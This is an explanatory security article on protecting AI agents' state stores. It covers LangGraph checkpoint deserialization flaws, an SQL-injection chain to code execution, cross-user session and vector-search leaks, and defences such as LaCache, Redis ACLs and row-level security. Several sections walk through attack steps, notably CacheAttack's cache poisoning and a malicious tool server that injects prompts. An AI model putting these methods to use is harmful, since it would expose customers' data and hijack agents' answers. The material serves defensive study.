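An attacker could exploit this flaw without any access to the store. LangGraph normally saved data as msgpack but fell back to JSON when certain invalid Unicode characters made that fail. In a demonstration from OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), an outsider's input contains an object with the reviver's marker fields, and a graph node fetches text with an invalid character. The worker saves both as JSON, using its own valid login. When it next loads the session, it runs the function named in the object.

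An attack would probably have failed if a customer had typed such an object into the kitchen shop's chat window, because the worker would have saved the message as a string, and the reviver checks only structured objects. It would have been more likely to work through a tool that fetched JSON from an outside website and converted it into Python objects.

#### CVE-2026-27794

LangGraph can cache a node's output, which would save the shop from repeating the same policy search. The cache's serializer could fall back to pickle when msgpack failed. OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026) lists three conditions for an attack: the developer has set up a cache, at least one node uses it, and the attacker can write to it. Caching is off by default.

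The advisory's examples of a writable cache include a Redis server with weak or no authentication and a cache shared with other services. The label that identifies an entry as a pickle is stored with the entry, so an attacker with write access could presumably set the label without waiting for msgpack to fail.

#### CVE-2026-28277

This flaw is in the msgpack extension that LangGraph used for checkpoints, so an agent could be vulnerable even if its developer hadn't turned on caching. An attacker could replace a saved checkpoint with one that named a dangerous function, which would run when the worker resumed the session. According to LangChain's advisory, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database as *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), the code could read cloud credentials and other secrets available to the worker.

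#### CVE-2026-48775

The last flaw was in the JSON reviver again, seven months after the first fix. The reviver could still rebuild objects that the application didn't expect, so someone who altered a stored checkpoint might be able to run code. LangChain restricted the reviver to constructing objects in the ordinary way. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026), a few checkpoints from before October 2025 may now load as plain dictionaries (sets of named values) instead of the original objects.

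OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) dates the disclosure to 16 June. Five days earlier, Porat had written that LangGraph's JSON format didn't lead to code execution.

### Updating LangGraph doesn't turn on the allow-list

The fix for the msgpack flaw relies on an allow-list, a list of the types that the worker may rebuild. A date would be on the list and a function that runs commands would not. LangGraph offers three settings:

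| Setting | Types the worker will rebuild |
|---|---|
| Default | Any type, with a warning in the log if it isn't registered |
| Strict mode | Only a built-in set of safe types, such as dates, decimals and certain LangGraph types |
| Strict mode with a custom list | The built-in set and the exact types that the developer names |

An operator turns on strict mode by setting the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to `true`. LangGraph then builds much of the custom list from the data types the developer declared for the graph, and adds LangChain's common message classes.

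In version 4.3.2 of the checkpoint library, released on 14 November 2026, the default still allowed any Python type. LangChain recommends that new applications use strict mode or a custom list, and it still warns in *jsonplus* that someone who can write to the checkpoint database may be able to run code. An up-to-date worker can therefore be vulnerable if the operator hasn't changed the default.

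Public records differ on whether a fix exists. GCVE lists version 1.0.10 as fixed, while OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), last modified in late October, still says "No known patch is public." OSV's description is more accurate for an operator who installs the update and changes nothing else.

LangChain apparently plans to make the default stricter. In *How to register type in langgraph*, a developer called sog quotes a log warning that LangGraph will block an unregistered type "in a future version". Before turning on strict mode, an operator can use these warnings to find out which types the application needs.

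#### Problems with the allow-list

A strict list can break an application if its developer forgets to name a type it uses. The automation company UiPath wanted to register a few of its own types for its customers. As *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json* explains, naming any types puts the serializer in strict mode, so customers' unlisted types come back as dictionaries. Code that expects the original object may fail.

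Checkpointers from other developers may not support the list. MongoDB's *[LangGraph] Upgrade API used for serialization to allow input of allowed_json_modules* shows that MongoDB's checkpointer at first gave developers no way to supply the list that LangGraph had introduced for JSON. MongoDB has since added one. With msgpack, if the checkpointer can't accept the automatic list, LangGraph may skip it and log a warning. A developer's own loading code can also bypass the list.

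### Running code without writing to the store

Porat, writing for the security company Check Point, showed that an attacker could exploit the msgpack flaw without changing any stored record. The attack combines the msgpack flaw with CVE-2025-67644, an SQL injection flaw in how LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer searched session history. In SQL injection, part of a user's input becomes part of a database command.

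Suppose the kitchen shop used SQLite for its checkpoints and let customers search their past sessions. The attack would work like this:

1. The attacker sends a search filter, which consists of a field name and a value. A normal filter might ask for checkpoints whose `step` is 1.
2. The checkpointer passes the value to the database separately, so it can't alter the command. But it copies the field name straight into the command, and the attacker's "name" contains extra SQL.
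3. The extra SQL makes the database add one more row to the query result. The attacker has supplied the row's contents, including a msgpack checkpoint that names a dangerous function.
4. The checkpointer loads the forged row like any other checkpoint, and the worker runs the function.

The forged row exists only in the query result. The attack writes nothing to the `checkpoints` table, so limiting the application to read-only access wouldn't stop it, and searching the table afterwards wouldn't reveal the forged checkpoint. The request might still appear in the web server's logs.

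Even without the msgpack flaw, an attacker could use the filter to read other people's sessions. Kodem's *CVE-2025-67644* reproduces an example from LangChain's advisory in which the injected condition is always true, so the search returns every checkpoint.

#### Who was exposed

The attack required a self-hosted LangGraph application that used the SQLite checkpointer and let untrusted users choose the filter's field names. An application that let users choose only the values was safe from this flaw. LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's hosting service, was not exposed because it runs on PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers choose another checkpointer. LangGraph's tens of millions of monthly downloads are therefore a poor measure of how many servers were at risk.

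Porat reported the flaws on 19 November 2025, and LangChain fixed the filter on 10 December, which broke the chain. NVD's *CVE-2025-67644 Detail* (2025) lists versions 3.0.0 and below of the SQLite package as vulnerable and 3.0.1 as fixed. LangChain added the allow-list for msgpack the following March. Porat also found that both the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers copied some supposedly numeric settings into SQL commands without checking them. LangChain changed this as a precaution.

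LangChain argues in its advisory that users who can choose arbitrary field names would normally be expected to have access to the checkpoint database already, so the filter flaw may not give them new privileges. This isn't convincing for a customer-facing search page, because the shop might let customers choose which field to search without intending to show them other people's sessions or let them run commands on its server.

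### The Redis filter flaw exposed data but didn't run code

Porat also reported a similar flaw in LangGraph's Redis checkpointer, CVE-2026-27022, and lists both SQLite and Redis users as at risk. But the published advisory for the Redis flaw describes only a data leak. OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) scores the flaw 6.5, with no effect on data integrity, and lists the affected package as the JavaScript `@langchain/langgraph-checkpoint-redis`.

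The checkpointer copied the user's filter into a query for Redis's search feature, where a vertical bar means "or". Kodem's *CVE-2026-27022* shows how an attacker could turn a search of one session into this:

(session = the attacker's AND source = *x*) OR (session = any)

The second half matches everything, so the search returns checkpoints from every session. The SQL injection adds a forged record for the worker to load, whereas this only changes which stored records the search selects.

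An application was exposed if it used the JavaScript package and passed user-supplied filters to the history search. Hard-coding the field names wouldn't have been enough, because the values were unsafe too. Version 1.0.2, released on 20 February 2026, makes Redis treat the special characters as ordinary text.

The JavaScript checkpointer for MongoDB later turned out to have a comparable leak, CVE-2026-48121. According to GCVE's *Langgraphjs*, an attacker could send a database operator where the checkpointer expected a session ID and receive another customer's checkpoints. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 1.3.1.

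### How serious is a flaw that requires write access?

LangChain describes both CVE-2026-28277 and CVE-2026-48775 as ways for an attacker to get further after a break-in. It argues in its advisories that in most deployments, the ability to change stored checkpoints "already implies a serious incident". It reports no known attacks and no practical way to exploit the flaws in existing deployments. For the msgpack flaw, this assessment does not account for self-hosted servers that still had the old SQLite filter when LangChain published the advisory in March.

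The clearest disagreement is over the severity of the cache flaw, CVE-2026-27794. LangChain gave it a CVSS score of 6.6. The Zero Day Initiative, the Trend Micro programme whose researchers found the flaw, gave it 8.1 in *LangChain LangGraph BaseCache Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). The scores differ only because LangChain assumes that the attacker needs high privileges, while the Zero Day Initiative states that an attack requires no authentication.

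For a flaw like this one, the CVSS formula adds a number for impact to a number for how easy the attack is, then rounds up to one decimal place:

score = 5.87 + (8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × *P* × 0.85)

The first number is the maximum impact. In the brackets, 8.22 is a constant, the first 0.85 means the attacker can work over a network, 0.44 means the attack depends on special conditions, and the last 0.85 means no user has to do anything. *P* stands for the privileges needed. The middle row of the table is calculated from the same formula and doesn't appear in either advisory.

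| Who can write to the cache | *P* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only an account with high privileges | 0.27 | 6.6 (LangChain) |
| Any ordinary account | 0.62 | 7.5 |
| Anyone who can connect | 0.85 | 8.1 (Zero Day Initiative) |

The right score therefore depends on how the operator configured the store. If the kitchen shop's Redis server has a strong password, an attacker must first steal a login or break in some other way, and LangChain's description is reasonable. If the server has no password, anyone who can reach it can write to it, and the Zero Day Initiative's score fits better. LangChain's own advisory gives an unauthenticated Redis server as an example of a vulnerable cache, which is hard to reconcile with a score that assumes high privileges. Wiz's count of exposed Redis instances suggests that such servers are common.

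The score for the msgpack flaw also depends on network access. LangChain scores it 6.8 for an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-83* (2026) gives 7.2 for an attacker who can connect from anywhere. Both scores are for an attacker with high privileges. If the checkpoints were in a passwordless store open to the internet, the formula would give 9.8.

LangChain is right that write access is already dangerous, since an attacker could forge records to obtain refunds. But code running on the worker can do more than the agent's tools allow. It could use the payment service's credentials to bypass the refund code's £200 limit, or copy the whole customer database.

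AutoGPT's flaw also requires high privileges and access from a nearby network, but it scores 7.6 because its rating counts the attack as spreading from one system to another. LangChain's ratings don't, even though an attacker with access to the store gains control of the worker.

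## What goes wrong when users or applications share one store?

A store can have a strong password and up-to-date software and still give one customer another customer's conversation. Agent workers often share a single login that can read every session. When a worker requests a record, Redis has no information about which customer the worker is serving, so it can't refuse the wrong one. The application has to keep users apart, and it usually relies on one or more of these methods:

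- It gives each session an ID and opens the session only for its owner.
- It starts each application's keys with a different prefix.
- It labels each entry in a vector store with its owner and searches only the entries with the right label.

Getting past them rarely requires database access. In most of the cases below, an ordinary user account was enough. The evidence comes from software advisories and laboratory tests, not from known attacks on real deployments.

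### Does the user own the session?

When the kettle customer comes back to ask about the refund, the browser sends the session ID and the worker loads the session. Before loading it, the application should check that the visitor is logged in and owns the session. If it checks only the login, any logged-in user can open any session whose ID they supply. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).

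Many systems use random UUIDs as session IDs. Each has 122 random bits, which makes guessing one infeasible. But few people treat session IDs as secrets. *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT* (Walker, 2026) lists web addresses, server logs, shared links, support tickets and screen shares among the places where session IDs leak.

#### Aegra

Aegra is an alternative to LangChain's hosting service. OSV's *Aegra has cross-user run injection in /threads/{thread_id}/runs (IDOR)* (2026) describes a flaw in versions 0.9.0 to 0.9.6 (CVE-2026-44504). Aegra checked whether users owned a thread when they asked to read it, but not when they asked the agent to run on it.

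In Aegra, an attacker with a victim's thread ID could start a run on the victim's thread. The output included the full checkpoint state, and the attacker's message stayed in the victim's history. With streaming turned on, the server sent back all the earlier messages before the agent did any work. The victim's list of runs didn't show the attacker's run, because Aegra recorded it under the attacker's name.

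Aegra relied on each developer to write authorization rules, and allowed any request that no rule covered. Its read functions also filtered by owner in the database query, but its run functions didn't. Version 0.9.7 adds an owner check to the run functions. It also returns "thread not found" when someone else owns the thread, so other users can't find out whether a thread ID exists.

#### AutoGPT

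CVE-2026-30950 let any logged-in AutoGPT user take over another user's session. AutoGPT has a function for people who start a chat anonymously and want to claim it after logging in. Walker traces the flaw through three layers of code:

1. The web handler checked that the caller was logged in, but not that the caller had any right to the session.
2. The next function loaded the session without specifying a user.
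3. The function that reads the data treated a missing user as an internal system request and skipped the ownership check.

AutoGPT then saved the attacker as the session's owner in Redis, where the entry lasted 12 hours. The attacker could read the whole conversation, while the victim saw only a loading symbol. The primary database still listed the victim as the owner, so the session stayed in the victim's sidebar and never appeared in the attacker's. A later save could make the change of owner permanent.

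The attack worked because AutoGPT used the copy in Redis to determine who could read the session. ZeroPath, the security company Walker writes for, reported the flaw, and AutoGPT fixed it two days later in version 0.6.51.

Other agent software has had similar flaws. *Chainlit vulnerable to improper access restriction* (2026), an entry in Japan's vulnerability database JVN, reports that users of the chat framework Chainlit could view other people's threads or take ownership of them before version 2.8.5. According to Rapid7, the memory functions in VoltAgent versions up to 2.1.20 let users read, change and delete one another's conversations.

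#### A leak that needs no attacker

Customers can also end up in the same session by accident. Spring AI, a Java framework, used a default conversation ID when the developer didn't supply one. Spring's *ChatMemory DEFAULT_CONVERSATION_ID causes unintended cross-user data leakage* (2026) warns that this could expose one user's data to another. If the kitchen shop's developer had forgotten to set the ID, the model would have received the kettle customer's name and address along with the next customer's message.

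A developer testing alone would probably not notice, since all the messages belong to one person. The fix removes the default ID, so an application that doesn't supply one now stops with an error.

### A key prefix is not a permission

Two applications can share a Redis server if each begins its keys with its own name, such as `kitchen:` and `garden:`. This prevents accidental clashes, but Redis treats the prefix as just part of the key. An account with access to every key can therefore read both applications' records. The operator can prevent this with ACL rules that limit each account to a key pattern. Without such rules, the separation depends on the code using the right prefix every time it accesses a key.

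Open WebUI added an instance prefix to every Redis key except the lists of tool servers and terminal servers, according to OSV's *Redis Cache Keys tool_servers and terminal_servers Missing Instance Prefix* (2026). Sharing one Redis database between several installations, for instance in different regions, is a documented way to run Open WebUI. Installations that did so all read and wrote the same two lists.

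Suppose the kitchen shop and a garden shop under the same parent company each run Open WebUI on one Redis server. The flaw, CVE-2026-44552, would allow this attack:

1. The attacker is an administrator of the garden shop's installation, or has gained that role through another flaw. They have no account at the kitchen shop.
2. They add a tool server that they control to the garden shop's settings. Open WebUI saves the new list under the key `tool_servers`, overwriting the kitchen shop's list.
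3. A kitchen shop user asks for something that requires a tool. The kitchen shop's installation reads the list from Redis and offers the attacker's server to the model.
4. The model calls the attacker's tool. The request carries chat content and the user's identity. If the user has linked an outside account to the tool server, it also carries an access token for that account.
5. The attacker's server returns a false result, which Open WebUI gives to the model as ordinary tool output. It could contain a wrong price or a prompt injection, with the effects on refunds already described.

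The kitchen shop's installation shows no error, because the list is in the correct format and the expected place. Even with strong passwords and careful settings, its administrators could still be vulnerable to a colleague at the other shop.

Only someone with an administrator account could do this, but a company might well give that role to people at one shop whom it wouldn't trust with the other shop's customers. Version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw, but the prefix still separates two installations only if the operator gives them different ones. The default for every installation is `open-webui`.

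### Tenant filters in vector search

A tenant is a customer, team or company whose data should stay apart from everyone else's in a shared system. The kitchen shop keeps all its customers' long-term memories in one index, with a user field on each. When the agent looks for memories relevant to a query *q* from user *u*, it should search like this:

results = the *k* entries with the highest sim(*E*(*q*), *eᵢ*), among those where *userᵢ* = *u*

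Here *E* is the embedding model, *eᵢ* is the embedding of entry *i*, and sim is the similarity between two embeddings. If the code leaves out the last condition, the search still works. It may even return closer matches, because other customers have also complained about broken kettles. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced leaks between users to such pooled searches.

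#### Missing filters

Open WebUI had five code paths from a chat request to the vector store, and three of them didn't check access. In the example from OSV's *Unauthorized File and Knowledge Base Content Access via RAG Vector Search* (2026), one user shares a document with another and later withdraws permission. The second user can still name the file in a chat request and ask what it contains, and the model answers from the matching passages.

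ChromaDB searches only one tenant's database when it looks up a collection by name, but it deliberately drops that restriction when the request gives the collection's ID. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) quotes the developers' comment that "we can uniquely identify the collection so we don't need to filter databases". The ID does identify the collection, but it doesn't establish that the caller may use it. Anyone with an account and the ID could read, change or delete another tenant's documents. HiddenLayer found the same flaw in ChromaDB's Rust server, so switching from Python to Rust doesn't fix it, though it does avoid a separate flaw that allowed code to run before login.

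The chat application LobeChat also searched documents without checking the user, according to Spain's cybersecurity institute in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59098* (2026).

#### Filters that users can rewrite

Open WebUI's fix for its missing checks had a gap. OSV's *RAG ACL Bypass in Milvus Multitenancy Mode* (2026) explains that the new check allowed any unrecognized collection name, in case it belonged to an old or temporary collection. When Open WebUI used the vector store Milvus in multi-tenant mode, it then copied the name directly into the search filter. An attacker could supply a name containing extra conditions that made the filter match everyone's documents. GitLab's *RAG ACL Bypass in Milvus Multitenancy Mode* (2026) dates the disclosure to 17 June.

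Spring AI had the same flaw as LangGraph's Redis checkpointer in three places. Spring (2026) reported in March that users could alter the filters that many applications use to separate tenants. In April, Spring's *VectorStoreChatMemoryAdvisor conversation scoping can lead to cross-tenant memory exfiltration* (2026) described the same problem with a user-supplied conversation ID. In August, Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026) described a third case, which could expose chat messages stored in Redis from every conversation.

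| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Open WebUI, CVE-2026-44560 | No access check on three of five paths | 0.9.0 |
| Open WebUI, CVE-2026-54019 | Collection name could alter the filter, with Milvus in multi-tenant mode | 0.9.6 |
| ChromaDB, CVE-2026-45830 (Python) and CVE-2026-8828 (Rust) | No tenant filter when the request gave a collection ID | No fix as of 12 June 2026 |
| LobeChat, CVE-2026-59098 | No user filter in document search | Affects versions up to 2.2.9 |
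| Spring AI, CVE-2026-22729 | Filter value could alter the filter | 1.0.4, 1.1.3 |
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-40966 | Conversation ID could alter the filter | 1.0.6, 1.1.5 |
| Spring AI, CVE-2026-59319 | Metadata value could alter a Redis search | 2.0.1 |

The same program often had the right check elsewhere. Three other functions in Spring's Redis class made user input safe before searching, two of Open WebUI's five paths checked access, and Aegra and AutoGPT both checked ownership when a user asked to read a session. When each function has to repeat the check, developers can easily leave it out of a new one.

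### How a semantic cache mixes up users

If *f* is the embedding model, a semantic cache treats two questions *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the same when

sim(*f*(*p*₁), *f*(*p*₂)) ≥ *τ*

The threshold *τ* is typically 0.7 or 0.8 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so "My kettle came broken, can I send it back?" and "How do I return a damaged kettle?" may get the same stored answer. If that answer includes the first customer's address, the second customer would receive it too.

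An ordinary cache can use a cryptographic hash of the text as its key. Changing one character changes the whole key, so finding another text with the same key is impractical. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that a semantic cache needs similar texts to match. This makes it possible to construct a text that matches when it shouldn't.

#### A lower bound on wrong answers

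Zhang and colleagues also derive a minimum for how often a match must be wrong. Let *h* be the probability that a question matches a particular stored answer, and *g* the probability that this answer would be right for the question. Then:

Pr(wrong answer, given a match) ≥ 1 − *g*/*h*

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 questions, the stored answer about damaged goods is right for 60 of them, and the cache returns it for 80. At most 60 of those 80 matches can be right, so at least 20, or 25%, are wrong. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.06/0.08 = 25%.

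The bound shows that a loose threshold guarantees mistakes, but not that a strict one prevents them. If the cache returns the answer for only 50 of the 1,000 questions, the formula gives a negative number, which rules nothing out. The bound also applies to whatever mix of questions the cache receives and doesn't measure how easily an attacker can construct a match.

#### CacheAttack

Zhang and colleagues' attack, CacheAttack, does construct one. The attacker needs only to send ordinary messages to an agent whose cache serves several users. They have no access to the database, can't edit stored answers and don't know which embedding model the cache uses. The attack works like this:

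1. The attacker chooses a question that other users are likely to ask and writes a malicious request.
2. On their own computer, they add a short string to the request and adjust it until the embedding of the whole text is close to that of the question.
3. They send the text to the agent. The model answers it, and the system stores the answer in the cache.
4. Another user asks the innocent question. The cache finds a match and returns the attacker's answer, so the question never reaches the model.

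For step 2, the attacker uses a public embedding model *g* as a stand-in for the cache's own. If *a* is the attacker's text and *v* the victim's question, the search minimizes

1 − sim(*g*(*a*), *g*(*v*)) + *λ* × perplexity(*a*)

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, and *λ* sets the weight given to perplexity. Including this term makes the string look less like gibberish, which helps it get past filters.

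A cached answer comes back faster, so the attacker can tell from the response time whether a text matched. One version of the attack tests every candidate on the real system, which requires waiting for old entries to expire between attempts. The other tests candidates on a local copy first and uses the real system only for a final check. The table shows how often, in percent, the victim's question matched the planted entry.

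| Cache | Tested on the real system | Tested on a copy first | Simpler search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTCache, which reuses answers | 86.9 | 83.1 | 36.2 |
| SemShareKV, which reuses the model's internal vectors | 85.8 | 80.4 | 34.0 |
| AWS Bedrock | 80.6 | 78.2 | 12.4 |
| Azure API Management | 88.3 | 86.7 | 15.2 |

The first two caches average about 86%, the figure that Zhang and colleagues give for response hijacking. In a separate test on agents that cache tool calls and their results, the attack produced a match 90.6% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a demonstration with a trading agent, a user asked about market news and the cache returned the attacker's planted order to sell 5,000 shares.

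These rates are for conditions that favour the attacker. The main test used 50 victim questions, and the attacker knew the exact wording of each. The tool-call test used a malicious request that the model, Qwen3-8B, was already known to obey. The hit rate also varied with the choice of stand-in, from about 50% to 87% across pairs of embedding models.

Customers' questions to a customer-service agent may not be difficult to predict. An attacker could plant an answer to "How do I get a refund?" that gives a fraudulent phone number. The shop's Redis password and ACL rules wouldn't stop this, because the worker writes the planted answer with its own valid login.

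#### Defences against collisions

The simplest defence is a separate cache for each user, which stops the attack from crossing between users as long as the application applies the user filter correctly. But the kitchen shop would lose most of the benefit of caching, because one customer rarely asks the same question twice. Another defence, adding a secret string to every text before computing its embedding, reduced the hit rate by only 21 percentage points at best.

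*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, a small model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache returns the stored answer only if its opening is similar enough to those tokens. The attacker can choose the question freely but has less control over the model's answer.

Liang and colleagues prove that this works under two assumptions. Let *y* be the genuine answer and *y\** the attacker's, with *yₖ* and *y\*ₖ* their first *k* tokens. Let *d* be the distance between embeddings and *n* the length of the shorter answer. Two texts more than *δ* apart count as a match with probability below *p*. *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1.

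- The answers differ substantially: *d*(*y*, *y\**) > *δ*/*C*.
- The openings reflect that difference: *d*(*yₖ*, *y\*ₖ*) > *ε*ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *d*(*y*, *y\**).

Together, these assumptions mean that the openings are more than *ε*ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *δ*/*C* apart. If *k* is large enough that *ε*ⁿ⁻ᵏ is at least *C*, this distance exceeds *δ*, and the check catches the attack with a probability of at least 1 − *p*. In the tests, more than 95% of answer pairs met the first assumption, and the first 20 tokens preserved nearly all of the distance between the full answers.

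The next table compares LaCache with two other defences. The attack columns show the percentage of cases in which a planted answer still matched, counting only those where the model had produced the malicious answer. The last column shows how often a harmless rewording of a question still got the stored answer.

| Defence | CacheAttack | Order to print a given answer | Order to ignore the question | False background text | Harmless rewordings |
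|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 91 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Perplexity filter | 65 | 87 | 93 | 97 | 95 |
| Language model as judge | 1 | 47 | 44 | 87 | 99 |
| LaCache | 0 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 93 |

Attackers who knew about LaCache and tried to satisfy both checks succeeded in at most 4 of 200 attempts. When they asked the model for a normal answer first and the harmful text afterwards, 17% of attempts succeeded, because the opening looked genuine. In most of these cases the correct answer came first and often contradicted what followed, so a careful reader might notice.

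The proof also doesn't cover false answers that closely resemble the true one. Liang and colleagues think such attacks are harder to carry out and of limited value to an attacker. Their claim of limited value is doubtful for a shop, where changing one phone number in a genuine refund reply could be enough for fraud.

LaCache is somewhat slower than an unprotected cache because even a successful match requires generating a few new tokens. In four scenarios, it preserved an estimated 73–97% of the unprotected cache's computing savings.

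### What response times reveal

The time difference that CacheAttack uses to test its matches can also reveal what other people have asked. If the answer to a question about a particular customer's refund comes back unusually fast, someone has probably asked something similar. *Mirage* (2026) describes attackers who send a rapid series of almost identical questions, changing only the name or other detail they want to discover.

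Its proposed defence looks for such bursts and delays the replies. In tests on a semantic cache, the defence cut the timing gap to 5 milliseconds or less and made three attacks no better than random guessing. It didn't delay any of the harmless questions in the test.

Model servers that share an attention KV cache between users have a similar leak. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) uses a simulation in which the first token of a reply takes 5 milliseconds for a cached prompt and 50 for an uncached one. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that the gap grows with the length of the shared text, but that waiting times hide it on a busy server. An attacker may therefore learn more at night than during the shop's busiest hours.

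### Memory that users share on purpose

Some organizations want their agents to use what they learn from one person to help another. Doing so can leak information even if every access check works, because the users have permission to read the shared memory.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) gives the example of a research group that shares one agent. A scientist runs crystallography experiments, and the agent saves the preferred methods and settings in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent summarizes the playbook and reveals the first scientist's unpublished research. In this hypothetical example, the leak requires no attack.

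The kitchen shop could have the same problem if its support staff shared an agent memory. A note that one customer had returned three kettles because of a hand injury might help the next employee choose a replacement, but it would also disclose the injury to everyone who used the agent. Removing the customer's name might not hide their identity if the note still included the order number or the unusual circumstances.

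Someone can learn that a record exists even if the agent never repeats it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an attack called MRM-MIA, which combines the answers to several questions to test whether a known item is in a chat agent's memory.

One difficulty is deciding what to share. *AIM* (2026) has a language model label each memory as private or shared so that users don't have to, but reports that no existing benchmark tested this kind of labelling. Bhattarai and Vu would instead put security labels on stored information and have ordinary code enforce them outside the model, because attackers can write text that misleads a model. Code can enforce labels reliably, but a person or system still has to choose the right ones.

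*Who Remembers What?* (2026) tested shared memory with invented users and found little leakage, but still warns against deploying it without access control and a privacy review. It also says users should be able to consent to sharing, inspect what the agent has learned from them and delete it. Deletion may be the hardest to provide. Once an agent has combined several people's experiences into one general rule, removing one person's contribution may require rebuilding the rule from the others' records, if the organization still has them.

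## How does protecting a state store differ from protecting a primary database?

The kitchen shop stores the kettle customer's address in its PostgreSQL database, and the agent's checkpoints copy it into Redis. PostgreSQL can restrict which users read each row, while Redis can restrict access only by command and key name. But PostgreSQL's row-level controls work only if someone turns them on, and in 2026 researchers found thousands of applications where nobody had.

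Moving the agent's state to PostgreSQL would give the shop better tools, but the state would still differ from a primary database in two ways. It is a copy of data, held outside the tables whose rules protected the original, and a model reads it and may act on it.

### Redis and PostgreSQL, control by control

The table compares the open-source versions. Hosted services often add encryption and require a login.

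| Control | Redis and Valkey | PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Login on a new installation | None for the `default` account, which may do anything | None for users of the same machine; nobody else can connect until the operator adds a rule |
| Permissions | By command, key pattern and message channel | By table, column and row |
| Encryption in transit | TLS, off by default | TLS, off by default |
| Encryption on disk | None built in | None built in, but an extension can encrypt chosen values |
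| Audit log | A short list of refused logins and commands | Off by default, but can record every statement; an extension can record which tables each one used |
| Backups | Snapshots, with an optional log of writes | Full copies plus a log of changes, which together can restore the database to a chosen moment |
| Deletion | Keys can expire by themselves; related keys have no link to one another | Rows don't expire by themselves; deleting a customer can also delete the rows that refer to that customer |

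When Redis introduced ACLs, it gave the default account full access so that existing programs would still work. PostgreSQL's official container image, by contrast, will not start without a password unless the operator explicitly overrides the check.

Orca Security also says that relational databases in general typically enforce authentication from the start, but whoever packages the database can undo this protection. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-16503* describes a one-click template from the hosting company VPS.org that started PostgreSQL on every network address with the password `postgres`. Docker's firewall rules also bypassed the host's usual firewall, as they can with a published Redis port.

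The difference in audit logs matters most after a break-in. Redis's log records only what the server refused, so an intruder who had the agent worker's password would leave no trace in it. The `MONITOR` command shows everything the server is doing, but it slows the server down and works only while someone is connected and recording the output. The shop would probably have to assume that the intruder had read every conversation. With PostgreSQL, it could check which tables the intruder had queried, if it had already turned on logging.

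### An ACL for the support agent

The shop could give its agent workers an account like the one below. Redis takes the command as a single line.

```
ACL SETUSER support-worker reset on >a-long-random-password
  ~kitchen:session:* ~kitchen:mem:* %R~kitchen:tool_servers
  +get +set +hset +hgetall +expire
  (~kitchen:chat:* +rpush +lrange)
```

| Part of the rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| `reset on` | Clears any earlier rules and activates the account |
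| `>a-long-random-password` | Sets the password |
| `~kitchen:session:*` and `~kitchen:mem:*` | Allow the worker to read and change session and memory keys |
| `%R~kitchen:tool_servers` | Allows the worker to read the list of tool servers but not change it |
| `+get` to `+expire` | Allow five commands and no others |
| The part in brackets | Allows the worker to add messages to a chat history and read them, but not edit or delete them |

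The rule starts with `reset`, which leaves the account inactive and with no access to any commands or keys, according to Valkey's *ACL SETUSER*. `reset` is easy to leave out. Upstash's *ACL SETUSER* says that each new call adds to the rules an account already has, so if the operator deletes `~kitchen:mem:*` from a setup script and runs it again without `reset`, the worker keeps its access to the memories.

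The read-only pattern and the rules in brackets both require Redis 7.0 or later. Redis' *ACL SETUSER* calls the bracketed rules a selector. Redis runs a command if either the main rules or a selector allows it, so the main key patterns must exclude the chat history. Otherwise, the worker could overwrite it with `SET`.

This account is much safer than the default one. It can't empty the database, run the scripts that RediShell depends on, or list the names of keys. The last restriction is needed because a key pattern limits only the keys given to a command as arguments, and a command that lists every key is given none. Without it, anyone with the worker's login could read customers' email addresses in the names of the rate-limit counters. A real worker would need a few more commands, for instance to search its memories by similarity. Valkey's *Documentation* says that a client can also log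 in with a TLS certificate instead of a password, which avoids having a password that could leak.

#### What the ACL can't express

The most serious gap is that the account can still read every customer's session, because Redis sets permissions by account and the worker uses the same account for every customer. The shop could create a Redis account for each customer, with a key pattern that matches only that customer's keys, but it would have to manage thousands of accounts and make the worker switch between them.

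An ACL also can't restrict the contents of a value. A worker allowed to change a session hash can change any field in it, including one that records staff approval. No ACL rule can keep a refund below £200 or let only a manager's account change "pending" to "approved". Similarly, an attacker with the worker's password couldn't rewrite an old message in the append-only chat history, but could still add a forged one at the end.

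### What row-level security adds

PostgreSQL can keep customers apart with one rule for all of them:

```
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer_id')::bigint);
```

Before each group of queries, the worker sets `app.customer_id` to the ID of the customer it is serving. PostgreSQL then adds the policy's condition to every query on the table. If a developer forgets to filter by customer, the query still returns only that customer's orders, and if they forget to set the ID, it fails with an error. Missing filters of this kind caused several of the leaks between users described earlier.

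The worker still chooses the ID, so the policy can't stop an attacker running code on the worker. The policy also doesn't apply to administrators, to accounts with permission to bypass it or, normally, to the account that owns the table. Small applications often have the worker log in as the owner, in which case the policy normally has no effect.

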